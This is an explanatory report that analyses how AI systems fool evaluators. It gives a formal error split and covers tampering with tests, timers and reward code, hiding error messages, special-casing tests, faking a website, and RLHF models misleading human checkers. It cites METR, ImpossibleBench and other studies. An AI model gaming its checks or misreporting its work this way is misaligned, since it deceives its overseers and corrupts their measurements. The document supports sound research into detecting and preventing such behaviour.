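# Fooling an evaluator's observations and producing outcomes it misjudges

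## How an outcome becomes a score, and where errors enter

To train many AI systems, developers have a person or a program score what the system does, and a training algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score stands in for what the developers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the score without delivering what the developers want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, lists several distinct mechanisms under this term, including exploiting a learned scoring model, exploiting a set of tests, and manipulating the software environment in which the tests run.

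*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples, two of which show how different the mechanisms can be. In a grasping task, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which made the person scoring it think it had grasped the object. In the racing game Coast Runners, a boat that earned points for hitting green blocks along the track kept circling to hit the same blocks, although the goal was to finish the race quickly. The person scoring the hand was mistaken about what had happened, while the boat was rewarded for hits that really took place. Telling such cases apart requires tracing how the result of an action is turned into a score.

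### From the world to the number

An outcome is the state of the world that the system's actions bring about. It includes the parts nobody looks at. Call it s.

The evaluator (whatever assigns the score) rarely has direct access to s and instead gets an observation, such as camera images, sensor readings, a log file, or a report the system itself wrote. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives a deliberately simple example in which an AI assistant installs software by running commands and can redirect error messages so that they never reach the screen. A user who sees no error cannot tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid the message from a failed installation.

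The evaluator's observation depends on both the outcome and the state of the channels that report it. We can write the observation as O(s; k), where k is the state of those channels, such as where the camera points, whether its feed is live, and which lines of the log get through. k0 is the state in which the channels work as intended. The notation is adapted from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), who allow a range of intended states because a robot can turn its head, and so change what its camera shows, without deceiving anyone. They call it tampering only when the system pushes the relationship between world and observation outside that range.

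The evaluator turns the observation into a score, E(O(s; k)). It may be a person, a suite of software tests, or an agent's own value function (the agent's internal estimate of how good a situation is). Very often it is a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an output or outcome. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a setup in which the reward model learns from a user's feedback while the agent trains on the reward model's scores. This approach is attractive because, for many tasks, a user can evaluate a result more easily than produce it.

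The feedback is often a comparison between two results. In the usual statistical model, the chance that a person prefers result A to result B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training fits the scores to the choices people made. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two other evaluators in common use, AI judges and programmatic checkers such as unit tests. In the paper's formal treatment, each kind of evaluator computes a number from a prompt and an output, so anything about the world that the output doesn't reveal cannot affect the score.

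During optimization, the training algorithm tries many behaviours and shifts the system toward those that score well, regardless of why they do. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, the experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. As training went on, the agent's performance according to the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. For language models, *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark comparison in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a variant of it that had gone through reinforcement learning (training by reward), did so in 13.9%. The survey treats this as suggestive only, which seems right because the comparison covers one model family under one protocol.

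A neighbouring field studies adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines them slightly more narrowly, as modified samples that make a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. Its well-known examples include stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs and altered images that sent autonomous vehicles into oncoming lanes. A reward model can have the same weakness, and an agent in training can find it, though, as Leike and colleagues observe, the agent cannot give the reward model any input it likes. It has to act in its environment to bring about the observations that cause the error. Adversarial examples come in several types, and they do not all enter the chain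 from outcome to score at the same point.

### Splitting the error into three

Two more quantities let us locate an error. The true value V(s) is how good the outcome is for the people the system should serve. People usually can't measure it directly, so they rely on evaluators. The informed verdict F(s) is the score the same evaluator would give if it knew every relevant fact about the outcome.

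A score can differ from what the scorer's own standards would support. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B, with utility function U, that gives an agent A a reward B(y) for an action y. Problems arise when B(y) is a worse estimate of U(y) than A can make, which can happen even if B is smarter than A.

The total error is the score minus the true value, E(O(s; k)) − V(s). Add and subtract two things: the score that the same outcome would have earned through honest channels, E(O(s; k0)), and the informed verdict, F(s). Grouping the results gives

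E(O(s; k)) − V(s) = [E(O(s; k)) − E(O(s; k0))] + [E(O(s; k0)) − F(s)] + [F(s) − V(s)]

The first bracket is tampering, the part of the score that comes from channels not being in their intended state. The second is missing or misread evidence, the amount by which the evaluator would still overrate the outcome if every channel were in order, because the channels show too little or the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion from them. The last is wrong valuation, the error that would remain even if the evaluator had full knowledge of the outcome.

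Tampering and the evidence error add up to E(O(s; k)) − F(s). When that sum is positive, the observation is fooled, meaning the evaluator scores too high because its picture of the outcome is false or incomplete. When the valuation error is positive, the outcome is misjudged, meaning the evaluator has the facts but still scores a bad outcome as good.

This report's way of splitting the error does not come from the literature. The equation is only algebra, and its intermediate quantities cancel whatever their values, so it cannot be evidence for any claim about AI systems. It is useful for specifying which error is meant, which is often unclear in published measures. Wang and colleagues define a "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward, which is the total error with its sign reversed and not split into parts. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error, the amount by which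 an outcome looks better to the person than it is. They give their evaluator the correct values from the start, so wrong valuation is always zero in their model and all of the error is fooled observation.

### A stolen diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the example of a diamond in a vault. In the passages reproduced in the essay *Core assumptions of ELK*, an AI system controls a building full of sensors and actuators meant to protect the diamond from theft. The system's plans can be so complicated that people cannot tell whether the diamond is safe or only appears safe.

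Suppose a thief has taken the diamond, so the outcome is worth 0 to the owner. The camera feed is a loop of old footage showing the diamond on its stand, and the evaluator gives a 10. If the feed had been live, it would have shown the room from a poor angle, with the stand half out of view and no sign of a break-in, and the evaluator would have given a 6. If the evaluator had known everything, it would have given a 1, because its scoring rule awards a point for an undamaged vault even when the vault is empty.

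10 − 0 = (10 − 6) + (6 − 1) + (1 − 0) = 4 + 5 + 1

Of the 10 undeserved points, 9 come from fooled observation and 1 from misjudgement. Discovering the loop and restoring the live feed lowers the score to 6, which is still badly wrong. Better cameras can lower it to 1, but they can't remove the last point, because the evaluator would award it even with the empty stand in plain view.

In a different case, the feed is live, the angle is good, and the evaluator has every relevant fact about the theft. It still gives a 10, because its rule covers only whether anyone forced the door, and the thief had a key. The three parts are now 0, 0 and 10, but the score and the owner's loss are the same as before, so nobody could distinguish the cases using those two numbers alone.

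The parts of a score's error can also have opposite signs and offset each other. If an evaluator would mark a good outcome 3 points too low and a doctored report adds 3 points, the score is correct despite both errors.

The line between tampering and missing evidence depends on what one counts as "intended". If the installer had specified a well-placed camera, the honest score might have been 2, and the same theft would split into 8, 1 and 1. The software installation raises the same difficulty. Lang and colleagues treat a hidden error message as part of the state of the world, which a fixed observation function then reports, so the user's mistake counts as missing evidence. If the routing of error messages is instead treated as part of k, the mistake counts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues face the same problem with a picture held in front of a camera, because in a literal sense the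 camera still shows whatever is in front of it. They classify the picture as tampering because they consider how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task. The boundary between fooled observation and misjudged outcome is unaffected, because it depends on F(s), which does not depend on k0.

The equation also assumes the evaluator stays fixed. If a system rewrites the program that computes its reward, it replaces E with another function. The error then includes another term, equal to the new function's score minus the old function's score for the same observation. Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function and distinguish it from tampering with the function's input.

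The score equals the true value plus tampering, evidence error, and wrong valuation, and a training algorithm rewards a point from any of these sources equally. Wang and colleagues argue that optimization drives systems into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there. If so, which failure appears will depend largely on which is easiest to produce in a given setting.

### Telling the evaluator the facts

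In practice nobody has exact values for these quantities, but it is usually enough to ask, more roughly, whether the evaluator would change its score if told the facts. The points it would take back come from fooled observation. Any excess over the true value that it would still award comes from misjudgement. In the diamond case, the evaluator takes back 9 points and still awards 1.

ARC's report contains an early form of this test. It discusses facts that are not visible on screen, such as camera tampering, but that "would change our evaluation of the predicted future if we learned them" (quoted in *Core assumptions of ELK*).

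By this test, the robot hand is a case of fooled observation, because the person would withdraw the good mark if told that the hand was hovering in front of the object. The same is true of a student who copies homework, another example from Krakovna and colleagues, at least if the teacher cares whether anyone learned the material. A Lego-stacking robot in their collection is different. Its task was to put a red block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over. The bottom face really was high off the ground, so a correct measurement would still produce a high reward.

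How a failure is classified depends on who or what counts as the evaluator. The designers of the Lego task would mark the flipped block down at once, but the reward during training came from a formula. Switching from one evaluator to the other midway through the analysis changes the classification.

What the evaluator is told must cover everything relevant, and the evaluator must believe and understand it. If a programmer reads every line of some code but overlooks a bug, the mistake counts as misread evidence, because the programmer had the evidence and one sentence pointing out the bug would lower the score. The message must also contain only facts, such as "The diamond is gone." Saying "You ought to care less about the state of the vault" is an attempt to change the evaluator's standards, and a change in the score in response to it doesn't show what the evaluator had failed to see.

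The common distinction between gaming and tampering differs from the one between fooling an evaluator's observations and producing outcomes it misjudges. For Leike and colleagues, reward gaming exploits a reward function that gives high reward to undesired behaviour, while reward tampering interferes with the process that computes the reward. They count a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as gaming, but if the model misreads such an input, the error is one of missing or misread evidence, and so belongs with fooled observation. Everitt and colleagues go further and call tampering with the input a type of gaming. Wang and colleagues classify cases by where the exploit occurs, and their class for attacks on the evaluator includes both errors that a system hides from a judge and the judge's own blind spots.

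The test may not work for learned models, which include some of the most widely used evaluators. We can explain the facts to a person, and we can look up which quantities a hand-written formula uses and supply their correct values. But a learned model that accepts only images has no input through which anyone could tell it that the feed is a recording. If a model accepts text, someone could add a sentence with the missing fact, but if the model never met such sentences in training, its new score may reflect the strangeness of the input more than any judgement of the outcome. In these cases F(s) may be undefined. The tampering part of the error is still defined, because it compares two observations that the model can accept, but the rest, E(O(s; k0)) − V(s), cannot be divided further. We can give the facts to the people whose ratings trained the model, and their answer may be useful, but it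 is the informed verdict of a different evaluator.

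## Tampering with measurements

Everitt and colleagues precisely define the part of a score's error that comes from tampering. In what they call reward-function-input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function alone and changes the function's input. In one of their hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers that a bug in its GPS receiver lets it appear to be at its destination without going there, and it stops driving.

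### The relation that has to hold

A reward function works as intended only if its input depends on the world in the way the designer assumed. For example, when a diamond enters the goal area, a diamond should appear in the image. Tampering takes the relation between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside its intended range. Everitt and colleagues characterise this relation, somewhat loosely by their own account, by the effect that intervening on a task-relevant feature has on the input a moment later.

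The definition refers to task-relevant features because of cases like a picture placed in front of a working camera. The picture doesn't change how the camera's image depends on the full state of the world. But suppose it is a photograph of a diamond, and someone takes the real diamond out of the goal area. The image stays the same, though it would have changed if the photograph weren't there, so it no longer depends on whether the diamond is in the goal area, which is the feature that matters.

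This kind of tampering is also harder to check for than a corrupted reward function. A reward function takes a string of bits, so an engineer can feed it any test input and compare the result with the expected one. The input to the channel that supplies those bits is a state of the world, so to test the channel, an engineer has to create that state, for instance by removing the diamond.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

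Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small gridworld, where an agent must bring diamonds to a goal area and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. In the basic version, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. In the version with tampering, only four tiles above and to the right of the agent are visible, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area.

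The grid also has two special tiles. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to the agent's view of a visible tile, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and if it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

The agent therefore earns the highest reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show a diamond, then walking to the goal area. The grid holds one real diamond. If the agent never moves it, and all four visible tiles lie inside the goal area, the reward function counts 4 diamonds in an area that contains none. It would have counted 0 through a clear lens or with full knowledge. In the terms used for the stolen diamond, the split is 4 − 0 = 4 + 0 + 0, so the whole error is tampering. An agent that moved the real diamond to the goal area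 without tampering would have earned 1.

The reward function is easy to fool partly because it uses only the latest observation. If it used the full history of actions and observations, it could reward the agent only for taking one step up, walking right and stopping, the route that delivers the diamond. Everitt and colleagues concede that this is impractical, since anyone able to write such a function could program the route directly. They also consider basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are.

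### From action to reward

The argument about incentives rests on a causal diagram. Write A1 for the agent's action, k2 for the state of the observation channel after it, O2 for the resulting observation and R2 for the reward. Tampering follows the path

A1 → k2 → O2 → R2

Visiting the special tile changes the lens, which changes the image, which changes the reward. Honest work follows the path A1 → s2 → O2 → R2, where the agent's push moves the diamond and so changes the state of the world, s2. Both paths reach the reward through O2, and this reward function has no other input that could distinguish them.

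Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Any such event must lie on a path from an action to the reward in the diagram. The diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow represents only possible influence and doesn't show its size. So they claim only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper. In the gridworld, the agent does have this goal, because four fake diamonds bring more reward than one real diamond.

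The diagram also has arrows from each observation to the agent's next action. When the agent and the reward function share a view, placing a fake diamond over a tile hides information that the agent may need. Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing a view weakens the incentive to tamper. It may not eliminate the incentive, because an agent that already collects the maximum reward in the goal area has little use for more information. If the two have separate views, the agent can cover the reward function's lens while keeping its own clear, which strengthens the incentive.

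### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau described the problem a decade before the gridworld, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that every signal from the world passes through before it reaches the agent. The box initially passes everything on unchanged. At each step, the agent chooses an action on the world and a program for the box to run. The world has no access to the program.

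Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its input, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r the reward it expects on average if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth more than P, because the agent gets 1 whenever the box is real. Abstaining is worth less than P·r + (1 − P), a figure that generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore turns to the box, at the latest, when

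P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5 the threshold is about 67%, and for r = 0.9 it is about 91%. Good prospects from honest behavior can delay the switch, but as long as r is below 1, the agent still switches at some level of confidence.

A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is to make its observations meet some condition, will also use the box if faking success takes fewer steps than achieving it. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking takes three steps and the real work takes ten, the agent switches to faking once P exceeds 2^(3 − 10), or about 0.8%. A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a sequence it can predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has reason to leave the box alone, since it learns nothing about the world beyond the box from a signal it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment,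 and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

All four agents have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. The result shows what maximising a signal favours, but not whether a trained system would find the box.

Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box and reward-function-input tampering as the same problem. The goal-seeking agent fits that description exactly, because its utility function takes observations as input and the agent fakes them. The reinforcement learning agent fits less well, because the box lets it overwrite the reward itself. It can replace that one number and still receive everything else about the world, while the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to blind themselves. The loss of information that comes with self-deception in the 2011 work is also what makes a shared view safer than separate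 views in the gridworld.

### Changed measurements and weak tests

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning agents of the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Coding agents have since acquired it. When an agent writes software, the outcome is the program and what it does. The channel is the test files, the timer and the scripts that collect the results, and the observation is a list of passes and failures or a running time. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on detecting cheating by coding agents, points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. The agent's view is also separate from the grader's, so it loses no information by altering a test and can still read the original code.

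ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that *Truthgate* uses, turns coding tasks into versions that no legitimate solution can pass, so every pass is evidence of cheating. Frontier models often pass, some by modifying the tests and others by special-casing them, which means writing code that gives the right output only for the inputs the tests use.

An agent that rewrites a test so that it always passes has tampered with the measurement, because the result no longer depends on the program. Someone could replace the program with a broken one and the test would still pass. If the agent instead special-cases the program for the test's inputs, the test still works. It correctly shows that those inputs give certain outputs, and it would fail if someone broke those outputs. The evaluator's mistake is to infer that the program works on other inputs, so this counts as missing or misread evidence rather than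 tampering. Both cases fool the evaluator's observations, because an evaluator who learned what the agent had done would withdraw the points.

Running a clean copy of the tests where the agent cannot reach them defeats altered tests but not special-casing, which only new test cases can expose. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) used both precautions in *OWE-Bench*, which tested fourteen models on 26 long engineering tasks. Their scoring software runs offline, apart from the agent's workspace, with its own copy of the checking code, and scores each submission on cases the agent never saw. Language models reviewed all 2,912 trials, and people checked each finding included in the count. In 38 trials (1.3%), the agent had tried to raise its score without doing the intended work.

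No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Agents also failed to recover hidden answers, and in seven trials where Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded shortcuts for the practice functions, the submissions failed the hidden checks. Eight other attempts earned some credit without tampering with the grader. Six returned stored copies of publicly supplied example parts in a design task, and two kept working memory outside the permitted workspace. Cole and colleagues set these scores to zero. These results come from a hardened benchmark, since they had agents deliberately try to cheat on each task before accepting it. They warn that a model with no observed attempts may still be capable of making them.

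*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faults, has produced both kinds of failure. Some agents deliberately used a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix to pass the checks. A check run during a temporary recovery can accurately measure the system's current state but mislead the evaluator about whether the repair will last. In an earlier version of one task, an agent gained access to the grader through a flaw in the environment.

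*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking by AI agents, describes a case that is harder to classify. GPT-5.2 had to restore a connection to an outside website, and a test checked for particular content on the site's page. The live site no longer served that content, so even a successful repair would have failed the test. The agent built a local imitation of the site with the expected content, and the test passed. The agent had not altered the test, which still checked whatever page it received. But because that page now came from the imitation, the test would keep passing even if someone cut the connection to the real site. This is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, although an inspection of the test file would find nothing wrong.

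*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where a flawed reward signal needs fixing and cases where the environment needs fixing because it leaves the agent too free to bypass the challenge. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy, because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task. The boundary of tampering is unclear for a similar reason. Programmers may want an agent to add tests or update obsolete ones, just as a robot's designer wants it to turn its head. Unless the task description states which edits are acceptable, that is a matter of interpretation.

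### How often agents cheat

Most published counts of cheating do not separate altered measurements from other kinds. In October 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT, a dataset for testing how well AI monitors can spot behaviour that undermines an evaluation. It contains 10,919 records of 21 models working as agents on 403 software and research tasks.

METR had prompted the model to misbehave in 1,505 of the runs, chiefly by underperforming on purpose. That leaves 171 runs with unprompted behaviour of interest. In 103 of these, or about 60%, a model tried to bypass or ignore the constraints of its task, which METR calls generalised reward hacking. METR also lists 32 cases of giving up with ample resources left, 15 of reasoning about elements of the task and 34 of miscellaneous behaviour, and some runs have several labels. The other 9,243 runs are benign or presumed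 benign. Reviewers confirmed 1,014 of these, and METR expects an error rate of about 6% among the rest.

METR warns against dividing 103 by 10,919 to conclude that agents cheat about 1% of the time, because it found the cases by looking for anomalous scores and suspicious keywords, and it reviewed only some of the runs. The label is also too broad to show how often agents tamper with measurements. For example, it covers a model that wrote its own training examples although the task forbade hand-written ones, which breaks a rule without changing any measurement.

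In one real case, an agent told to make a program run faster altered the clock that the scoring script used. An AI monitor read the record of the run, gave it a suspicion score of 0 and stated that the agent had not interfered with timers, even though the altered clock was plainly visible in the code. METR's best monitor did better on the whole, catching 87% of reward-hacking runs at a setting that flagged 5% of harmless ones.

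Rates vary widely between settings. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites earlier METR figures of 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks and over 30% on research engineering tasks. It also reports that the newest Claude models tested in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) had a rate of 0%, compared with the 13.9% already mentioned for R1-Zero. That benchmark counts exploits of "evaluation mechanics", such as a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script, so its rates also combine several ways of getting an undeserved score.

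In June 2026, cheating became frequent enough to spoil a measurement that METR makes of most frontier models, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

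According to the news outlet Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lower figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR is especially doubtful of the higher figure, because other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggest that the model's software and research skills are not far beyond those of its rivals.

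The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours reflects successes that the automatic scoring recorded and METR withdrew after finding out how the model had obtained them. But tampering may account for little of the gap. In METR's examples, the model extracted information about a hidden test suite and, in another task, hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A correct answer obtained this way passes a test that works as designed, and the evaluator's mistake is about how the model arrived at it. METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the environment and using forbidden strategies, and the post gives no separate count of altered measurements. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how much cheating it observes. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

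### Agents with access to their own scoring code

An agent that can reach the scoring code may change the function that computes its reward. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models in a series of environments that became progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions in new environments, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of cases, but it persisted after the researchers retrained the models against gaming and after they trained them to be harmless. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and describes the result as concerning evidence of what models can do, but notes that such artificial training may never arise naturally.

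Self-improving agents have such access by design. They repeatedly edit their own harness, the software around a language model that runs its tools, evaluates its results and decides which version to keep. A developer can lock an ordinary agent out of the grader, as Cole and colleagues did, but a self-improving agent's task may include improving the evaluation code. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a large, mostly harmless set of edits in which two lines replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 before the program saves it.

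A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, audited the published runs of five such systems. It flagged at least one problem in 84.6% of iterations for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM, 29.6% for ScientistOne and 18.3% for AFlow. The flagged changes often survived in the ancestry of the best-scoring agent. This would be expected if selection rewards false gains as readily as real ones, and it means that later versions inherit the corrupted measurement.

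These percentages should be treated with caution because the runs have no verified labels and the auditor makes mistakes. When Wang, Zhang and Shao planted tampering edits and harmless counterparts in real code, the same auditor located 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. An iteration can contain many edits, and if a clean iteration had ten, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag it nearly half the time. Ordinary edits may well attract fewer false alarms than the planted harmless ones, which resemble tampering. A flagged change may also involve permissions, missing components or results credited to the wrong version, so even a perfect auditor's count would exceed the number of falsified scores.

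## Misleading reports and incomplete views

An evaluator can score a bad outcome too high even when every camera, log and test works as intended. They may show too little of the outcome, or the evaluator may rely on the system's own account of its work.

The simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp an object is an early example. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. The person spent less than an hour choosing, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience, so the person judged only a small sample of what it did.

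The grasping hand fooled people because a single flat image doesn't show depth. A hand hovering near the camera can look like it is closed around something further away. The camera worked properly, but its image lacked the evidence people needed to judge the grasp. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The post describes this as a fix for one particular problem, and someone had to notice that the hand was empty before anyone could make it.

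### Deceptive inflation

Lang and colleagues give a general account of such failures. In their model, the agent sees the full state of the world, but the person judging it sees only observations. From an observation o the person forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability they give to each possible sequence of events s′. They then value the run at the average true value of the sequences they consider possible:

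G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is the sequence that really happened, O(s) is what the person saw of it, G is the true value of a sequence, and the sum runs over every s′. The person compares sequences by their apparent value, G_obs. Standard training treats the comparisons as if the person had seen everything, so with enough comparisons it learns G_obs and rewards the agent accordingly.

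A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Let J be the average true value of a policy's runs and J_obs their average apparent value. E⁺ is the overestimation error averaged over those runs, counting zero for any run that doesn't look better than it is. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same in the other direction. A policy π shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy π_ref if

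E⁺(π) > E⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref)

Compared with the reference policy, the first condition means that the person overrates the policy by more, and the second means that the policy looks better overall. Lang and colleagues use the truly best policy as the reference. They tie the conditions to a philosophical definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Neither condition refers to what the agent knows or intends.

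### A hidden installation error

The main example assigns points to the software installation in which an agent can hide error messages. The agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. A working CUDA installation adds 10 points, and a failed one subtracts 5. Because the user dislikes hidden errors, a hidden failure subtracts 6. The extra penalty for hiding is adjustable, and the experiments set it to 1.

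A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent hides error messages. If the log shows only the drivers, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or hid a failure, for a total of 1 − 6 = −5. If the user considers both explanations equally likely, the expected value is −2. A failure with a visible error message is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the user values it correctly. Hiding the failure therefore lowers the true value by 1 point but raises the user's estimate by 2.

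If CUDA installs half the time, honest logging has an average value of (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. Hiding errors has an average value of (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but its value appears to be (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, so training selects it. Compared with honest logging, hiding errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5, which satisfies both conditions for deceptive inflation.

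How suspicious would the user have to be to prevent this? Let p_H be the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log is silent, and r the extra penalty for hiding. Hiding looks better than a visible failure when 1 − p_H(5 + r) > −4, or

p_H < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is about 83%. Even a user who thinks a hidden failure is the more likely explanation can still reward it, because an admitted failure is certain to look bad.

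Lang and colleagues also show that the problem disappears if the user is an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the agent behaves, because such a user's estimates would be correct on average. Their model keeps the user's belief fixed during training, but a real user who kept discovering hidden failures would presumably become more suspicious, and hiding failures would eventually stop helping the agent.

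### Overjustification

But suspicion has a cost too. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent's options after installing the drivers then have these average values:

| Option | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA with errors visible | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | −3.4 | −2.9 |

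Stopping is the best choice, but it looks worst to the user because it produces the silent log that the user distrusts. Training instead selects the visible installation, which will probably fail. The agent loses 3.5 points of real value, and the only benefit is a log that the user doesn't suspect.

Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. A policy shows it relative to a reference policy if

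E⁻(π) < E⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref)

The person underrates the policy by less, but the policy is worse. In this example, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0 while the true value falls from 1 to −2.5. The paper's analogy is a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

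Overjustification doesn't itself fool the user's observations, because the user scores the visible installation correctly. The user instead misjudges the better option, which the agent has learned not to take.

By definition, J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻. If training selects a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, then E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher for the selected policy. Either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification. This result, the central theorem of Lang and colleagues, assumes that a given state of the world always produces the same observation.

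An agent can learn to skip work if the user trusts silent logs too much. In a second example, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. With default logging, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a silent log can mean either that it succeeded or that the agent never tried. Suppose the installation works half the time and the user loses 1 point from verbose logging. If the user believes a silent log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success, training selects an agent that skips the installation, and the user credits it with work it didn't do.

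### Approval without correctness

The agents in these examples mislead by omission. Lang and colleagues don't cover systems that directly report to people how things went, such as an AI asset manager that falsely assures a client that investments are growing. Language models routinely write such reports. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model, affects people's ability to check these reports.

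In one task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. An evaluator with access to the passage had 3 minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs for algorithmic problems, and evaluators had 10 minutes per program and could run their own tests. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students as evaluators, and didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

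The question-answering model was trained in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on human evaluations of similar answers and arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

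| Training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that evaluators considered correct, rose in all three cases, while actual correctness barely increased. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, measured on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up making more errors than they would have by guessing at random.

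After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the evaluators caught the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the error in the trained model's program, which passed 26.8%.

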